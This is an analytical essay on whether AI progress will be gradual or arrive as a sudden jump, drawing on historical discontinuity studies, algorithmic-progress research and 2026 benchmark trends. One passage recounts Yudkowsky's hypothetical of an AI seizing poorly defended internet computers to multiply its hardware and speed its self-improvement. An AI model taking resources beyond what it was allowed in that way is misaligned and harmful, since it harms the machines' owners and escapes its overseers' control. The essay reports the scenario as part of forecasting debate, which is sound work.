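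A broad field progresses more smoothly than a narrow one because good and bad years in different parts of it partly cancel out. If a hundred independent subfields contribute equally, the random variation in their total is, in percentage terms, a tenth of the variation in any one of them. This smoothing fails if one subfield can suddenly matter more than all the others combined, which people who expect a jump think may happen.

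Christiano made one forecast in this discussion that tests his confidence in competition. He estimated that Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times what they would cost without its lead over competitors, and he predicted that rivals would reduce this markup. He admitted that he had lost a similar bet the year before, when the other semiconductor shares he had bought rose 50 percent and Nvidia's rose 70. Five years later, Nvidia was still the dominant supplier of AI chips, although its rivals could see the profits. A single case proves little, but it shows that large sums of money and a well-known goal don't always close a lead within a few years.

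Christiano was also uncertain. He gave about a 30 percent chance that world output would double in one year without first doubling over four years, and 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme scenario that Yudkowsky expected. The two bet on the mathematics olympiad but had trouble finding any other near-term event on which their forecasts differed.

### What competition cannot supply

Competition can find useful intermediate versions only where they exist. Christiano's claim that a worse version is easier to build is about which designs are possible, and investment can't change that. In the artificial task that Baherwani and colleagues studied, a model that has learned to use two of the three cells that matter is still right only half the time, so a thousand companies at that stage would all have products that do no better than guessing.

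If a gap is cheap enough, competitors will still pay to cross it. Suppose a crossing costs $50 billion, has a 10 percent chance of success and would be worth $1 trillion. The expected payoff is $100 billion, so a company that can afford to lose $50 billion should try. More companies also shorten the wait. A team with a 1 percent chance of success each year would take about a hundred years on average to succeed. If a hundred such teams work independently, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds in the first year.

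But none of these teams has anything to sell until it crosses the gap. Competition has shortened the stall, but if returns beyond the gap are high, the jump is as large as it would have been with one team. Competition mainly changes who benefits, because with many teams close behind, the first to cross may keep its lead for months rather than years.

Competition may even make a long gap harder to cross. A company that spends ten years on a project before it yields a product can lose its customers to a competitor that sells a small improvement every year. Projects that go that long without returns tend to need funding from a government, a rich patron or a company with spare profits from its other business.

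Whether such gaps are common in technology is an empirical question, and Christiano and Yudkowsky both appealed to history to answer it.

### Counting jumps in the history of technology

Researchers at AI Impacts spent several years looking for past cases of abrupt progress. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they began by collecting around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Many came from people who answered a question on Facebook or Quora or wrote to the researchers personally (AI Impacts, 2019). The researchers then looked for data to trace progress before and after each change.

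AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose the record length for a bridge has been growing by 10 metres a year, and ten years after the last record someone opens a bridge that is 600 metres longer. At the old rate this would have taken 60 years, so the bridge is 50 years early. A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate and one of at least 100 years as large.

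The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, can depend heavily on how one extends the earlier trend. If a record stands at 100 and has lately grown by 2 a year, a leap to 400 represents 150 years of progress along a straight line, which makes it a large jump. Along a curve that grows by 2 percent a year, the same leap represents only 70 years, which makes it moderate. AI Impacts therefore calls jumps "robust" if it judges them to be a clear break with the past trend.

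A study of 38 trends in 21 case studies found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them large. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump, and fifteen contained a large one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts 37 trends and applies the stricter test. It reports ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress, at the previous rate, on some measure. Five more events caused smaller but robust jumps.

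Several of the largest jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The table's figures for messages come from AI Impacts, and those for military payloads come from AI Impacts (2015).

| Year | Event | What crossed faster | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | Messages and payloads | 1,465 |
| 1858 | First telegraph cable | Messages | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second telegraph cable | Messages | 1,335 |
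| 1919 | First non-stop flight | Payloads | 351 |
| 1957 | R-7 intercontinental missile | Payloads | About 500 |

The longest bridge span jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress eight times. Other trends had no such jump, even where one might have been expected. For example, AI Impacts reports that penicillin did not cause a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

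Columbus's ships averaged only 5.8 knots on the second voyage, so that jump is enormous mostly because earlier progress was so slow. When a trend has hardly moved for centuries, even a modest improvement counts as centuries of progress. A large jump in this record may therefore mean that a long stall ended and progress resumed at an ordinary pace.

The transatlantic telegraph supports both sides of the dispute. An unfinished cable could not carry messages across the Atlantic, so it did nothing for transatlantic speed until it was complete. But shorter undersea cables, such as the one across the English Channel, had been profitable for years, and engineers learned from them how to make longer ones. In 1858, the first Atlantic cable increased message speed by as much as two thousand years of progress at the previous rate would have, but it worked for only about three weeks, and customers got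 little lasting benefit until 1866. Christiano's picture of a poor first version that people gradually improve is therefore a good description of how the cable's value grew, but a poor one of how message speed changed.

### The atomic bomb

Both sides accept nuclear weapons as the best example of a jump. AI Impacts finds that they were a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. This is its only historical support for the argument about the gun.

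The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, or some 3,400 tonnes of TNT for every tonne of bomb. The best conventional explosives are less than twice as powerful as TNT, and nothing had a yield per tonne between theirs and the bomb's.

The gain in destruction was smaller than the gain in explosive power, because a single large explosion wastes energy on what it has already destroyed. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power of the energy. One explosion of 15,000 tonnes therefore flattens about as much ground as 600 separate one-tonne explosions. Per tonne of bomb carried, it flattens about 140 times as much ground as the smaller bombs.

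The Manhattan Project had spent about $2 billion by its first three nuclear explosions, or roughly $670 million each. Leaving out radiation and fire, each explosion could replace 600 one-tonne bombs, which works out to about $1.1 million per bomb, more than the price of a new B-29 bomber at the time. The first atomic bombs were therefore an expensive way to destroy buildings, but they became a good bargain as the same factories produced more of them. Christiano similarly estimated in 2021 that, with a few more years and a few tens of billions of today's dollars, the bomb gave significantly more destruction or deterrence per dollar, though not an insane amount more.

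Yudkowsky replied that, with the right measure, someone can surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual. He has a point, because the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, and other governments cared more about what one aeroplane could now do to a city than about the price. As in the example of the gun, value per dollar rose in stages while power rose in one step.

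The bomb is also a real case of a gap. Less than a certain mass of uranium or plutonium produces no nuclear explosion at all. No private market would have paid for the years of work before the first test, but the American government did so during a war. Christiano thought it was no coincidence that the project took place in a country that accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions.

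Theory made it reasonable for the government to bet on the atomic bomb. A commenter on the *Conversation* contrasts the bomb with the steam engine. Thomas Savery built the first commercial steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits the efficiency of such engines, so early builders had to proceed by trial and error. Physicists, by contrast, could calculate how much energy a bomb might release before anyone had built one. Less than 2 percent of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb split, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that the first bombs were close to the physical optimum. But the government knew from the calculations that a working bomb would be worth having. AI developers can use scaling laws to predict a model's loss, but they cannot yet calculate what abilities an untried design will have.

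### How much the count can tell

AI Impacts probably found more jumps than a random sample would contain, because people tend to suggest cases that already look like jumps. It warns that its results are not a rigorous estimate of how often jumps occur, because it did not choose its trends arbitrarily.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* reviews the histories of 50 technologies and judges whether each contains a jump. Twelve of them (24 percent) seemed to have a plausible big one, including aviation, radar, aluminium and the car. Another nine had a medium one, eleven had a small one, and the remaining 18 probably had none. The paper guesses that a more careful study would confirm about a third of the twelve as large and robust, which would leave 8 percent of the 50 technologies. AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 32 percent of its trends.

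These judgements are quick and some are doubtful. The survey lists the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made modern chips possible. Commenters on the *Conversation* reply that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that computing per dollar kept growing at practically the same rate when the MOSFET arrived in 1959. According to another entry, Gutenberg applied Chinese printing methods to a simpler alphabet, but he almost certainly had no contact with Chinese printers.

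Even if the 24 percent figure is correct, it covers a technology's whole history. If such a jump is equally likely at any time over a hundred years, the chance of one in any given decade is under 3 percent. A commenter makes this point about AGI, where the question is whether a jump will happen near one particular stage. The reasoning is sound if that stage is like any other, but people who expect a jump there usually have a specific reason to think it is different.

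The number of jumps counted also depends on the choice of measure. AI Impacts expects miles per dollar to change more abruptly for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and more abruptly for scooters than for all transport. It leaves out of its investigation the moment when a measure first rises above zero, but under the gap model the important jump would come then, when a system first does something valuable that no earlier system could do at all.

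AI Impacts replies that an important new ability also shows up on some broader, older measure. Secure messaging between strangers is a fair test of this. Before the 1970s, no cipher let strangers agree on a key over a tapped line, so progress on that measure started from zero. But governments and banks had long sent keys by courier, so there was already a record of what it cost to deliver a key, and the new method should appear there as a sudden fall in cost. AI Impacts concedes that it may have systematically failed to look at such broad measures in the right way. And if an AI did something that no person or machine had ever been able to do, there might be no earlier record to compare it with.

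## Whether one missing idea separates current AI from superintelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how AI modelled on the human brain might work, has made a detailed modern case for a jump. By his estimate, over 95 percent of people who work on AI safety and governance picture language models improving continuously until they reach superintelligence. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models will never get there, and that somebody will eventually discover a different method that does. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that goes explosively from unimpressive to superhuman.)

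He expects a training run with the new method to take about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-4 did. One gaming graphics card might be enough, though he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. He thinks getting from the first results that impress anyone to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a forecast of fast progress through language models, allows millions of person-years for the same range. He expects the method to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less. He guesses that it will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says nobody knows.

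### A simple core of intelligence

Byrnes starts from the fact that no language model in 2025 could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. People do this without help from a more intelligent species, so some learning algorithm can do it. His whole forecast depends on his belief that language models never will, whatever developers add to them, but he does not argue for that belief in the essay.

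Byrnes's evidence for a better algorithm is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he regards it as one learning algorithm that starts out more or less random. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design that has changed little since the split from chimpanzees. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a useful simulation. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

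The cortex is good evidence that such an algorithm exists but weak evidence that it is simple. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information. Most of that has nothing to do with learning, but even 1 percent of the genome would be far longer than the core code that trains a language model.

The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only work done after the method is clearly relevant to AGI, for instance by doing intellectual work that language models cannot. Byrnes expects most of the work to come before that point. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which gives them human abilities quickly but leaves it unclear how to go much further. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical sign language that nobody had taught them. He argues that by the time such a system can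 use language and do original work, it has every part it needs, and developers can take it past the human level by making it bigger and faster and running more copies.

After that point, a smooth takeoff needs some bottleneck that allows impressive results but prevents superintelligence for years, and he cannot think of one. If researchers get stuck on details, they can consult the 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already written about the brain.

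In Byrnes's version of the gap model, language models can keep improving and selling while the new method stays little known and useful for little besides toy demonstrations. Anyone who tracks only the best available AI would see steady progress and then a jump. The jump would not depend on recursive self-improvement, because Byrnes thinks an AI able to do excellent AI research will already have crossed the critical range.

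### Objections to a sudden crossing

Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a method, which is Christiano's argument from competition. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the possible profits are extreme, but offers exceptions, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat in 2025. The suitcase and the bat are poor comparisons, since hardly anyone was paying for research on them. His example of the Riemann hypothesis is better, because mathematicians have tried to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859 and the proof may still turn out to be short.

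Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued in the most detailed comment on the essay that a weaker version of any new method will come first. Developers will combine it with language models, so its gains will partly blend into the existing trend. The first version that works at all will probably need an enormous cluster. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will have used a much bigger machine to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

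Greenblatt also argued that an early brain-like system might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that researchers would need time to remove that inefficiency. He cited language models as a precedent, because researchers took many years to develop them to their present state even though much of what makes them work can be explained in a 30-page guide. Hanson had made a similar point in 1998 with his single-page test, but he took it as evidence that the field has no simple core. Greenblatt's example shows that a field can take years to develop even if it has a simple core.

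Byrnes replied that a weaker version would come first, but that until it was nearly finished, it would only do things language models can already do. He also doubted that imitation would help it, because someone who hears a remark she doesn't understand learns more by asking what it means than by repeating it in similar situations. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from one another's examples, and that an AI could learn from far more examples than any person sees.

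The history of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, supports Greenblatt's view. Researchers first added its central component, attention, to an older kind of translation network in 2014, and it helped immediately. Three years later, the Transformer's inventors dropped the older network and kept attention, so the new idea was useful as an addition to the old method before it replaced it.

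Another commenter argued that evolution could only have built the cortex from parts that were each useful when they appeared, so researchers should be able to find useful parts too. One reply was that researchers may find the parts in a different order. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working engines, but somebody who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This reply is good if researchers reverse-engineer the brain, but weaker if they build their own systems and keep whatever improves them.

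Language models might also help to find the missing idea. Byrnes expected them to remain research tools comparable to a search engine or a programming library, which already looks like an underestimate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI had ported a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. If such systems do much of the searching, continued progress in language models brings their successor sooner.

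### How an overhang turns a missing idea into a jump

Greenblatt used Go to estimate that a system needs roughly 30 to 300 times as much training computation to get from skilled human to strongly superhuman play. Training compute has recently grown four- to sixfold a year, and at that rate a 300-fold increase would take three to four years. But if the first skilled system ran on one gaming card, its developers would need only 300 cards, which many laboratories already own. The same increase can therefore take years of gradual progress or happen in a jump within weeks, depending on how much unused computing power is available.

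Yudkowsky described this kind of overhang during his 2008 debate with Hanson. Computer chips then carried out about 2 billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second. He thought people had extremely fast machines but no idea how to use them for thinking, so the first correct design would bring high-grade thought to computer speed all at once. He suspected there was a similar overhang of scientific data, because people had not made efficient use of the experimental results they already had.

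He also imagined a "resource bonanza," in which an AI running on a thousand processors improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then gets 10,000 times as much hardware by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or legally renting a great many. Yudkowsky guessed that this might make it only ten times as effective, which would still cut the fifty years to five. Every later software improvement would also run on 10,000 times as many machines. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which can start a chain reaction without changing how each atom behaves.

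Extra hardware does little for a bad algorithm. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc, a database of hand-written common-sense facts and rules, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. AI Impacts pointed out that, for a jump in capability, new software also has to be much better than the software it replaces. The hardware then determines how far the benefit spreads at once.

Suppose a company owns a million chips and discovers how to build a system that does the work of one researcher. The company immediately gains a million researchers if each copy needs one chip, but only ten if each copy needs 100,000. If efficiency then doubles every six months, it would take about eight years to go from ten to a million. Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree mainly about which of these situations will come first.

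Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year and spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold. At those rates, five more years would multiply the available hardware by about 740. But investors would be unlikely to keep buying at that pace if language models had stopped improving, so a stall across the whole field would probably leave a smaller overhang. An overhang grows fastest while investment in the old method still brings returns, as Byrnes expects it to.

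### The argument from one algorithm

AI Impacts examined a more general version of this view before the current generation of language models. If intelligence is simple, researchers may discover it in a few steps or even one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring an enormous gain. Evolution seems to have found intelligence fairly quickly, and some people suspect that the mental operations needed to play Go would be enough for many other intellectual tasks.

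In another version of the argument, no idea is missing. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, may already be the one algorithm required, and developers may need only more hardware and some adjustment. Progress could then well be continuous, because developers add hardware gradually.

AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. Even if simple inventions cause more jumps than complicated ones, the chance that any particular invention causes one should be low. AI Impacts would change its view if it had both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that earlier searches missed.

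This is a good reply to someone whose only evidence is that intelligence might be simple. Byrnes offers more specific evidence from the cortex, but it supports the first finding only weakly and is irrelevant to the second. Several of the large jumps in AI Impacts' later survey came from big engineering projects, such as the Atlantic telegraph, rather than from simple ideas.

### How much progress comes from a few big ideas

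Hanson frames the question in terms of lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large innovations. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many small advances, with a few bigger ones once in a while. He adds that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, is not lumpy in any field. If the largest innovation covers 2 percent of the distance to superintelligence, a team that keeps it secret is only slightly ahead. To win everything at once, the team would need an innovation far larger than any in the usual distribution.

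Hanson also said what evidence would change his mind. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he proposed checking whether citations in recent machine learning are unusually concentrated on a few papers. This is a fair test of whether the field resembles others, but citations only roughly measure the size of an advance. A paper that cites both the Transformer and a small refinement of it adds one citation to each, although the Transformer may have contributed a hundred times as much.

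In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual innovations contributed to training efficiency. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed one innovation at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much extra computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and all of them together by less than a factor of 10.

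They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. LSTMs were the leading kind of language network before 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one, and they extrapolated it to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. A second change also mattered more at larger scales. Developers had been following a rule that made models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and in 2022 DeepMind corrected the balance with a model called Chinchilla.

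| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. This is much lumpier than Hanson's general picture. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress looks more punctuated than smooth, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

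Their figures for 2023 are extrapolations. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, and a small error in the LSTM's scaling trend would change the result considerably. The total is also about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and better data or many small innovations that they did not count may explain the gap. Their study ends in 2023, before the reasoning models that drove an acceleration on three of four capability metrics, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026).

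Genewein and colleagues take the opposite view, attributing efficiency gains largely to many incremental changes. They summarise AI research more broadly, while Gundlach and colleagues analysed one kind of progress, the efficiency of a language model's initial training. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are small in scale, but they are better evidence about that kind of progress.

Progress that comes largely from a few big ideas need not produce a sudden jump in capability. The Transformer's 77-fold gain in 2017 equals about four years of progress at the eight-month doubling time in the earlier study, and that trend already includes the Transformer. Much of its benefit came later, as developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a small scale of 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress they reviewed amounts to perhaps a 20-fold gain, so a researcher with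 one computer would have benefited much less than a large company did.

A smooth curve of algorithmic progress can continue for years without a new idea, so it does not necessarily reflect a series of small discoveries. If developers kept the same modern Transformer and only made it larger, its efficiency would still appear to rise by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but would not rise at all compared with a plain Transformer. In that case, the curve would flatten if computing power stopped growing.

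Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, uses these results to answer Greenblatt. If language models improved through thousands of small discoveries about learning algorithms, a new method would probably need thousands too. But he estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the 2022 correction, such discoveries have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. If that is right, researchers get close to the best possible version of a method soon after they find its main idea. He says the comparison is not very strong evidence and that he has no experience training language models.

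The comparison also shows how much other work a main idea can require. Byrnes notes that nanochat, a small model, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 but costs about 600 times less to train. He roughly divides the saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the machines and 8 from better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues from experience that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. People collect and clean data gradually. Byrnes answers that a brain-like system would not rely on such data and would need little computing power, so his argument again depends chiefly on the assumption that the new method needs little computation.

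His small group would also have trouble if the missing idea worked like the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm could perform worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. Researchers with a few graphics cards would reject it, and only a company willing to spend heavily on an apparent failure would discover its value. Anyone searching on a small budget would face a real gap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats such algorithms as weak evidence that past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to future ones.

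### The long wait for neural networks

Neural networks are the obvious example in AI of an idea that seemed to stall for decades before becoming the field's dominant approach. In 1969, Minsky and Papert proved that a network with only one layer of adjustable connections cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. More work on such networks could not overcome this limit. Networks with another layer can compute these functions, but there was no well-known way to train them, and many researchers moved to other kinds of AI.

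The missing method was backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts them all accordingly. Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became widely known only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in 1986. The first part of the wait was partly a gap, because the old networks had a hard limit, and partly an input stall, because few people were looking for a way past that limit or noticed when Werbos proposed one.

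After 1986 the returns were clearly above zero. In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. Banks began using a later version to read cheques in the mid-1990s, and by 1998 it was reading several million a day. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, another neural network, learned to play backgammon nearly as well as the best humans.

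These successes did not persuade the rest of the field. Other methods were easier to train and often did as well on the small datasets of the time. Byrnes describes deep learning as still a backwater in 2012. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up.

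AlexNet was closely related to the networks that read cheques. It had about 60 million adjustable parameters, a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known network of 1998, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics cards designed for video games. Better training techniques helped, but most of the jump came from an overhang of hardware and data. Gamers had paid for the development of the chips, and the internet had supplied the pictures. The main idea existed before the hardware it needed, which is the reverse of the situation Yudkowsky described.

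The jump was also smaller than its reputation suggests. The winning error rate had fallen from about 28 to 26 percent between the 2010 and 2011 contests. At that rate, AlexNet's improvement would have taken between four and five years, though two contests are weak evidence of a trend.

The number of AI researchers working on neural networks stalled for a long time, while the number of cheques read by machine grew steadily from the mid-1990s. That growth counts against Byrnes's expectation that a winning method will be useless until it is almost complete. But the history fits well with his claim that most of a field can neglect that method for years. The market for reading cheques funded one product but didn't lead other companies to scale up the method behind it.

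### LeCun's position and the four routes

LeCun thinks the field is again neglecting the right approach. He believes language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because a system can learn too little about how the physical world behaves from text alone. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the effects of actions, and use those predictions to plan.

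He therefore agrees with Byrnes that language models lack something essential, but he has long expected machines to reach human-level intelligence gradually, through several advances. Someone can believe that an idea is missing without expecting a jump, if the first systems to use it are likely to be as weak as the early neural networks were.

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat a paradigm shift as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside more computing power and data, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive self-improvement. They report a relatively broad consensus that the current approach is not enough even for AGI, but they expect researchers to extend it to add many of the missing abilities, such as learning continually after training. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a new architecture, and consider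 such shifts nearly impossible to forecast. They think a shift is most likely once researchers reach the limits of the current approach.

The four routes can run in parallel, and progress on one can speed up the others, so a missing idea would stop progress only if it blocked every route. If each route had an independent 50 percent chance of being blocked, all four would be blocked about 6 percent of the time, but the routes are not independent. If they all need the same missing ability, such as learning from experience, the chance of a general stall is close to the chance that the current approach can't produce that ability.

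## What the record of AI progress shows up to 2026

If every route to more capable AI were blocked at once, a measure covering many skills would stop rising even though developers kept working. Two measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, go back far enough to check for such a period.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single exam covers the whole period, because models reach the top of the old exams before they can score anything on the new ones. The index links the exams together. Epoch AI built the first version from nearly 40 benchmarks, and by November 2026 the index used more than fifty, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and estimates both from models that took several of the same tests. In simplified form, the expected score is

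score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between two models means anything. It also refits the whole scale as it adds models, which can move older scores by a few points.

GPT-4 took the lead in March 2023, with a score of 122 on the latest version of the scale, and kept it for about a year. That year is the closest the index comes to a stall, but it is weak evidence of a gap. Several rivals were approaching GPT-4's level, and nobody released a model trained with ten times as much computation, so nobody tested whether a much larger effort would have produced a more capable model.

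Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. The earlier rate is less certain, because Epoch advises caution with values from before 2023 and because the period includes the year when GPT-4 held the top score. A later Epoch analysis finds that the frontier has advanced linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

In the newest reading, from November 2026, Globaia gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which is 24 points more than GPT-5 scored 15 months earlier. That is about 19 points a year, faster than the usual rate, but one model can't establish a new trend. Epoch's range for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a difference of about seven points, or half a year of progress at the usual rate. The index therefore shows no stall after early 2024 and may show a recent acceleration.

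### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon because ordinary scores stop at 100 percent. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's formula. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

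The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

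In January 2026 METR recalculated the horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

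METR (2026) reports that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. METR's new task set lowered the estimated horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March 2026, METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

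The two measures agree closely. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent reliability. By that rule, fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days. Steady growth on Epoch's scale and exponential growth on METR's are therefore the same trend, although the agreement isn't independent confirmation because both measures cover many of the same models.

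By April 2026 the longest measured horizon was roughly 17 hours, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set contains too few tasks of that length. In January the set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the rest. Results from this set therefore can't be used to tell whether progress above 16 hours is steady, has stalled or has jumped.

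METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a report that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

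### Why single tests jump while the index does not

Scores on individual benchmarks have followed very different patterns. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of tests that people do well on without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the rules of small interactive environments. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems.

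| Test | Score at launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single digits, March 2025 | 77%, February 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable. The outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the launch score came from the original 50 problems and the later one from a corrected set of 43. But such a correction could not explain a rise from about 5 percent to all but one of the problems.

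*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives two scores for the same model, published on the same day. Each was obtained with a different harness, the software through which a model sees the game and makes its moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view. Only the Standard score should be compared with the scores of other companies' models. The 37-point difference required no new training, so a low score can come from the software around a model as well as from a missing ability.

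Epoch's formula shows how such leaps can occur while the index rises steadily. Suppose a benchmark has an s of 0.5 and capability rises by 15 points a year. A model scores 10 percent when its capability is 4.4 points below the benchmark's difficulty, and 90 percent when it is 4.4 points above. Models cover those 8.8 points in about seven months. For years beforehand, scores are close to zero even though capability is rising.

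Averaging many such curves hides the leaps. Suppose there are 40 tests of increasing difficulty, and models begin to make progress on a new one every three months and take six months to go from 0 to 100 percent on each. Two tests are then always rising, each at 200 points a year, so the average of all 40 rises by a steady 10 points a year for a decade. Someone who followed only one test would see its score stay flat for a long time, rise from 0 to 100 percent in six months, and then stay flat again.

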